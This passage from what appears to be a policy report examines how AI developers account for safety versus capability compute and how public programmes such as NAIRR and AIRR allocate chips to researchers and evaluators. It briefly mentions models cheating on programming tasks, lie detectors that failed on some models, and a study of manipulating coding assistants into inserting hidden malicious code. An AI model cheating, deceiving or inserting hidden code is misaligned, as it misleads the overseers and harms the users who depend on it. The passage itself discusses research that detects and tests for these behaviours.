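With an error of that size, the accounts would be much more useful for enforcing a cap on capability research than a minimum for safety research. Suppose it means six percentage points of all compute. A developer that reported 15% for capability research might really be using 21%, still far less than the 64% in the example. But a developer that used 4% for safety research could report 10%, two and a half times the true share.

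### Work that serves both purposes

Much safety research also makes models more useful. Training a model to follow instructions more reliably may prevent accidents and make it a better coding assistant. A test that reveals when a model cheats on programming tasks can also help the developer train a model that programs better.

Suppose a developer uses 4% of its compute for work that only improves safety and another 6% for work that improves both safety and capabilities. It could report a safety share of 4% or 10%, depending on whether it counts the second category. Anthropic's figure of 6% could also change if someone else classified the work.

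Dean and Larsen use the strict definition, which counts any work that improves capabilities as capability research. This makes sense if the aim is to slow capabilities down, because a developer could otherwise label its most valuable research as safety. They warn that this mislabeling can happen without deliberate deception, as staff learn which label gets a project approved. Under the strict definition, though, a developer close to its cap might drop a useful safety project because it would also improve the product. Dean and Larsen admit that a crisp definition is hard to write and that there are many edge cases.

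Gan's results suggest that this overlap is worth measuring. He assumes that a regulator fixes the shares before knowing how safety research works, then tests those shares against 13 possibilities. At the 11.5% cost to customers, choosing in advance raised the chance of catastrophe by at most 0.15 percentage points compared with an informed choice when safety work had no effect on capabilities. The increase reached 5.9 points when safety work also advanced capabilities, because safety research then cost customers less than the regulator expected, and the regulator could have required more of it at the same total cost.

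### Using the same accounts for outsiders

Compute for outsiders would be easier to verify, because an auditor would only need to know who used it, not whether the project was really about safety. Dean and Larsen's logs already record the account, model, time and number of tokens for each query.

An auditor could also compare the developer's figures with the evaluators' own records. If a developer reported giving ten evaluators 100 billion tokens and their records added up to 70 billion, the auditor would know that one side's figures were wrong. The auditor could also use the times and model names in the records to check whether the tokens arrived before a launch and were for the right version of the model. The developer's employees have less reason to dispute its figures and may never see them.

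The published categories would need to change, however. Dean and Larsen's scheme would count an evaluator's queries in the total for serving customers, but queries by METR's staff inside Anthropic would probably count as internal use. A separate category for outside evaluators would fix this, provided that the developer could not include its own contractors. Google would need another category for accelerators that its cloud business reserved for researchers, because those researchers might never query Gemini.

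Evaluators might worry that detailed logs would reveal their methods. For customers who had a zero-data-retention agreement with the developer, the proposed system would count the tokens in each query but not keep the text. An evaluator could therefore keep its tests private, and the allocation could still be checked.

Even perfect accounts would not show which evaluators a developer had turned away or which findings it had redacted. An auditor would need the list of applications to detect favouritism. Evaluators would need a contractual right to disclose redactions, like the one METR had at Anthropic.

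## Publicly funded compute and who can use it

Governments, universities and charities also own accelerators. A researcher who uses one doesn't have to rent chips from Amazon, Google or Microsoft, so with enough public machines there might be no need to reserve capacity in commercial clouds.

### The academic shortage

The earlier figures of about four GPUs per academic researcher and 85% with no cloud budget come from a survey in *$100K or 100 Days* (Khandelwal, Yun and colleagues, 2024). The survey ran for three weeks in April 2024 and recruited respondents through word of mouth, Twitter and academic Slack channels. Fifty researchers from 35 institutions replied, about 60% of them PhD students. The questions were about what one person or project could use, so a whole department might have far more. Respondents could typically keep their four GPUs for days at a time, and the best equipped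 could keep them for weeks.

The 2024 survey covered only fifty people. Even if Khandelwal and colleagues had chosen them at random, the true share without a cloud budget could easily have been 75% or 95%, and researchers frustrated by a lack of chips may have been more likely to reply. But an earlier survey, *Surveying (Dis)Parities and Concerns of Compute Hungry NLP Research* (2023), also found that most researchers had few chips. Of the 229 people in universities and industry who said how many GPUs they had access to, 62% had fewer than eight. *Who Gets to Do Computing Research?* (November 2026) still relied on the 2024 survey, although chips and models had changed a great deal since.

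The 85% figure also suggests that most academics don't depend on cloud providers for chips. Khandelwal and colleagues found that academics mostly used machines their institutions owned, because renting costs more. A machine with eight A100 chips cost less than $200,000 to buy, while reserving the equivalent on Amazon's cloud for five years cost about $650,000. If a university could rent by the hour at the same rate, buying would be cheaper only when it used the machine more than about 31% of the time. Electricity and staff costs would raise that threshold.

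Some shared academic machines are idle most of the time. *The National Research Platform* (2025) describes an American academic cluster with more than 1,400 GPUs, which were busy 21% of the time on average. This rose to 31% after the operators introduced reservations for the A100s. The cluster includes some much older chips, which may sit unused while researchers wait for the best ones. One of Khandelwal and colleagues' respondents reported waiting two or three days for chips, and another said waits were much longer around deadlines.

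Four 80-gigabyte A100 GPUs, with 320 gigabytes of memory in total, are enough for some safety research but not for studying the largest open-weight models. The largest language model that Goyal and colleagues audited for lies had 72 billion parameters, so it needs about 144 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter. A model with a trillion parameters needs about 1,000 gigabytes even at one byte per parameter, or at least 13 of these chips. It would have to run across several eight-chip machines, but 41% of the 2024 respondents said their institution's cluster could not do this, a problem that a national supercomputer would solve.

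### The American programme

The National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource (NAIRR) began as a pilot in 2024 under the National Science Foundation (NSF), a US government agency that funds research. It gives American researchers and teachers free computing time on existing machines, along with donated cloud services and model queries. *Who Gets to Do Computing Research?* reports that NAIRR supported about 900 research teams and educators in its first two and a half years.

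*Getting Access to NAIRR Pilot Resources* (Dahan, Michael and colleagues, 2026) lists the government-supported hardware, which includes 1,360 chips of the H100 generation, several hundred A100s, and 472 V100s, a chip that Nvidia introduced in 2017. Some of these machines also serve other research programmes.

Applicants to NAIRR submit a proposal of up to three pages, which at least two experts review. Successful applicants hear within three months, then wait another one to three weeks for access to the machine. For trial projects lasting up to three months, the review takes no more than two weeks. An academic studying an open-weight model can probably wait that long, but an evaluator with only a week before a launch cannot.

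Free access does not automatically reach the researchers with the fewest resources. *Who Gets to Do Computing Research?* reports that between 2014 and 2023, America's most research-intensive universities accounted for about 71% of the users of national research computers and roughly three quarters of the computing time. Those universities also have more staff to help write applications.

NAIRR is becoming permanent. In September 2026 NSF announced an operations centre for it, and Bruch (2026) puts the award at $35 million over five years. The centre will connect existing resources and support their users, so the award won't fund a large new supercomputer. In 2025, FedScoop's *NSF announces up to $35 million to stand up AI research resource* reported that Congress had yet to authorise a full-scale version.

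### The British programme and its first evaluation

Britain has concentrated its chips in fewer places. The UK government's *AIRR advanced supercomputers for the UK* describes the two machines in the first phase of its AI Research Resource (AIRR). Isambard-AI, at the University of Bristol, has 5,448 H100-generation Nvidia chips, four times as many as NAIRR's government-supported machines have. Dawn, at Cambridge, has 1,024 Intel chips.

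In November 2026 the government published a baseline evaluation of AIRR by the consultants London Economics. *The AI Research Resource and the UK's compute needs* (Salmon, 2026) reports that 43 universities had run 414 projects on the machines, and that about two fifths of users said access had led to new innovations, products or services. The machines met demand during the period London Economics studied, but there were signs that demand was starting to exceed capacity.

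*Why Did Britain Spend $300 Million on a Single Computer?* (Olson, 2026) reports that Isambard-AI now runs at more than 90% of capacity and that some applicants have asked for ten times the available computing time. In a May 2026 survey, 87% of users said they were doing work that would have been impossible without free access. Users have a reason to praise a free service, but the heavy use and the size of the requests also suggest that the need is real.

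The two-week audit on 64 chips costed earlier needs about 21,500 GPU-hours, which falls between AIRR's award sizes. UKRI's *Isambard-AI and Zenith AIRR supercomputers* describes a Gateway route for new users that offers up to 10,000 GPU-hours, enough to run 64 chips for six and a half days. The larger awards in UKRI's *AIRR compute opportunity* start at 50,000. The Rapid Access route offers up to 20,000, but only to small and medium-sized organisations developing AI products. The evaluator could run a smaller test through Gateway, or plan several audits at once and apply for a larger award.

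| | NAIRR pilot (US) | AIRR (UK) |
|---|---|---|
| Government-funded chips | 1,360 of the H100 generation, plus older ones | 5,448 of the H100 generation, plus 1,024 from Intel |
| Who decides | Expert reviewers, then a committee that includes the suppliers | A committee of UKRI, the state research funder; some public bodies allocate their own share |
| Time to use an award | Up to 12 months | 3 to 12 months |
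| Place of safety research | Part of one focus area | A dedicated share for the AI Security Institute |
| Commercial cloud | Companies donate services | The government plans to buy some |

The EU has a network of "AI Factories", supercomputing centres that particularly support start-ups and small companies. British researchers can use some of them through the UK's membership of EuroHPC, the European supercomputing partnership. California's SB 53, which also sets reporting rules for frontier developers, provides for a public cluster called CalCompute. A consortium is to deliver a plan for the cluster by 1 January 2027, but that part of the law takes effect only if the legislature funds it.

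### How much goes to AI safety

AI safety has become less prominent in NAIRR's published priorities. The University of Rhode Island's *NAIRR Pilot Resource Requests to Advance AI Research* (2024) quotes a call for proposals that listed "AI safety, reliability, security, and privacy" as a topic. By January 2026, according to Dahan and colleagues, the nearest focus area was AI methods that help scientific discovery and improve "interpretability, security and trust". Much the same research could still qualify, since Dahan and colleagues cite benchmarking existing models for capabilities, security and trust as an example of suitable work. When NSF announced the operations centre, it said NAIRR had supported over 800 research projects but did not say how many were about safety.

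NSF's *NAIRR at 2 years* describes two projects that use publicly funded chips for AI safety research. A team at the University of Louisiana at Lafayette tested whether an attacker could manipulate AI coding assistants into inserting hidden malicious code, and found a new security risk. Northeastern University is using the DeltaAI cluster for the National Deep Inference Fabric, which will let researchers across the country examine the internal computations of large language models. This shared installation could give many researchers white-box access to open-weight models that they could not run themselves.

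The UK government's *UK Compute Roadmap* (2025) promises the AI Security Institute (AISI) dedicated time on AIRR for evaluating models, attacking them to find weaknesses, and analysing the risks of frontier AI. AISI decides how to use this time, so it doesn't have to compete with cancer researchers for time on each project. A 2023 government press release had already announced priority access to the same machines for AISI's predecessor, the Frontier AI Taskforce. But the roadmap sets no minimum number of chips or hours, so nobody outside government could use it to show that AISI had received too little.

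AISI also supports outside researchers, mostly with money and commercial services. AISI says its Challenge Fund offered researchers anywhere in the world up to £200,000 per project. The Alignment Project, which AISI runs with other funders, awarded grants of £50,000 to £1 million in 2025 and can add cloud and API credits. Amazon offered up to £5 million in cloud credits, according to the UK government's announcement. At $3 an hour, the full amount would buy about 2.2 million accelerator-hours, as much as 250 chips could supply in a year. This government safety programme therefore relies on one of Anthropic's largest shareholders.

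The free safety-research cluster at the non-profit CAIS is much smaller than either national programme. Its combined peak speed is about that of 80 H100s, or 1.5% of Isambard-AI's. Applicants from other fields have to explain how their work would make machine learning safer. Because of this rule, a safety researcher may get more use from it than from a huge cluster that gives priority to nuclear fusion.

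### Donated services and their suppliers

NAIRR depends heavily on companies, and replacing their contributions would be expensive. In 2025 UIDP, an association of universities and companies, reported that NSF had invested $30 million in NAIRR, while companies were contributing services worth $80 million a year. This does not necessarily mean that companies supply most of the computing power, because the $30 million probably leaves out much of the cost of existing government machines, and companies may value their contributions at list price.

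Companies can also stop donating computing power. Dahan and colleagues' list for January 2026 shows Microsoft Azure, IBM and Voltage Park as available cloud providers, but marks Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud and Nvidia's cloud as "On Pause" without giving a reason. A shortage of chips or a routine gap between agreements could explain the pause. Either way, a researcher who had planned to use Google's donated TPUs would have needed another source.

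The suppliers also help decide where successful projects run. After the expert review, a committee with a representative from every organisation that supplies resources matches projects to machines. This makes technical sense, since Microsoft knows best what Azure can run, but it could also let a company see a plan to test its own model, or avoid hosting that test. NAIRR lets applicants who want only government-funded machines ask to hide their proposals from the other partners, but evaluators who need a company's donated services don't have that option.

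AIRR relies less on gifts, but the UK government plans to buy cloud capacity alongside its own supercomputers, partly to handle sudden increases in demand. It promises to use a range of suppliers to avoid depending too much on one. Buying capacity is safer than accepting it free, because a contract can set a quantity and a penalty for failing to deliver it.

*Nvidia's $250m UK AI bet sparks warning over 'foreign dependence'* (Koopman, 2026) reports a related concern that Nvidia's $250 million investment in British AI safety research could make Britain more dependent on American technology, since Nvidia already makes most of AIRR's chips. But for evaluators, Nvidia is probably a less troubling sponsor than the developer of the model they are testing. It sells chips to nearly every developer, so it has less to lose from a bad report on any one model than from a general loss of confidence in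 AI.

### Awards that researchers cannot use

A researcher may win an award and still need a university's permission to use it. In *After the Award*, Lavinda (2026), a chemist at Yeshiva University, calls this the "authorization gap" and examines what access programmes tell researchers about getting that permission.

The sample started with 15 programmes whose public documents Lavinda saved on 19 September 2026. Ten met the criteria, which included publishing their terms and either still accepting applications or planning a future round. Frontier developers ran six of these, universities or consortia ran three, and the tenth was NAIRR. Each programme's terms were sorted into ten categories in two rounds of coding, both assisted by AI models and each done without seeing the other's results.

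Lavinda had expected to find many hidden requirements, such as a signature that only a university could provide. Both rounds found just three across the ten programmes. They found many more gaps in what happens after an award:

| What the public terms left out | Programmes, out of 10 |
|---|---|
| A clear path from award to use without further action by the institution | 8 or 9 |
| Any measure of use or results | 7 |
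| How long access lasts | 6 |
| Who is liable for how people use it | 5 to 7 |

The top figure is the least reliable. It combines confirmed obstacles with possible and unclear ones, and the two rounds often differed on which were which (Cohen's kappa was 0.28, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement). Both rounds used AI models, so they may also share mistakes that comparing them could not reveal.

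Lavinda also followed one award, a 25-seat workspace for a scientific team that Lavinda led at an unnamed American university. The university's policy was that staff should contact its technology office before acquiring even free AI products. Lavinda asked for permission to use the workspace with public or unrestricted data. The system created a ticket, but 18 days later nobody had given a substantive answer. This is one case, reported by the person who made the request, so we cannot tell how common such delays are.

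Even a short delay matters when awards expire quickly. AIRR's Gateway users have three months from the start of a project, so an 18-day delay would use up a fifth of their time. Dahan and colleagues advise NAIRR applicants to apply only when they are ready to start at once. Lavinda suggests that programmes publish the share of awards that researchers actually use and how long researchers take to start. Publishing these figures would cost little and would help a funder decide whether to buy more chips or fix the paperwork.

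### Governments as suppliers

Governments also have reasons to prefer some users. UKRI's large AIRR call gives priority to fields such as materials science, nuclear fusion and medical research. Simon McIntosh-Smith, who directs the Bristol centre that runs Isambard-AI, told Olson that officials rank applications by quality and check them against government priorities. AIRR projects must also take place in the UK and aim to benefit the country, so an evaluator in Kenya could not apply alone.

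Start-ups compete for the same chips through Britain's Sovereign AI fund, which invests in young AI companies and gives them time on AIRR. In the fund's first three months, over 200 applicants asked for more than 67 million GPU-hours, according to Sovereign AI's *We're DOUBLING Compute Access for the UK's Most Ambitious AI Startups* (2026). Isambard-AI can supply at most 48 million a year across all its users. The government responded in June 2026 by doubling the start-ups' allowance, a few months before London Economics' warning about capacity became public.

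This support helps small rival developers such as Cosine, which is using Isambard-AI to train a language model for banks and other regulated businesses. But the support also gives the government a conflict of interest much like Amazon's. If an auditor wanted to test a model from a start-up that the fund had invested in, one part of the government would be allocating chips to examine another part's investment. I have found no case of a government refusing an auditor for this reason, and AISI's separate share should reduce the risk.

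### Ageing machines

Public supercomputers fall behind quickly. In November 2025, Isambard-AI was the eleventh most powerful in the world and Dawn was 92nd. Salmon notes that a year later they had fallen to 15th and 117th. The British government plans to expand AIRR twentyfold between 2025 and 2030, but in the same roadmap it expects demand for compute at the frontier to grow 10,000 times by the end of the decade. If the plan and the forecast both prove right, AIRR will be 500 times smaller relative to the frontier in 2030 than it was in 2025.

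Isambard-AI's chips together provide less than half a per cent of the computing power that Epoch AI estimated Anthropic was using at the end of 2025. This gap is a serious problem for anyone hoping to build a public rival to Claude or Gemini. It matters much less to a researcher examining an existing model, because running a model takes far fewer chips than training it. Older chips can still do this work if they have enough memory, but they also need staff and replacement parts. The British government warned in July 2025 that most of its public research computers would reach the end of their lives within 18 months.

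### Public chips and closed models

Researchers cannot run Claude or Gemini on a public supercomputer without the models' weights. The usual reply is that they can still learn a great deal from open-weight models. They can develop a method for detecting lies or reading a model's internal computations on an open model, then try it on a closed one with permission. Many other researchers can check the results on the open model because they can download it themselves.

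But a result from one model may not hold for another. Goyal and colleagues' lie detectors failed on two of four models under pressure, so an auditor who tested only the other two might have expected them to work on every model. Research on open models can produce better tests for Claude, but someone still has to run them on Claude.

Governments can also negotiate access to closed models. NAIRR's donated services include model queries from Anthropic and OpenAI, which help researchers whose universities could not pay for them. AISI tests closed models, some before release, under voluntary agreements with developers. A government can probably get better terms than a small non-profit because it has more to offer developers, including security expertise and goodwill.

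These agreements last only as long as both sides want them to, and another government can block access. In June 2026, Olson reports, the White House briefly barred foreigners from using two of Anthropic's advanced models. During the ban, a British university could not have tested either model, even with sole use of Isambard-AI. British evaluators would have needed an exemption from the American government even if they had a contract with Anthropic.
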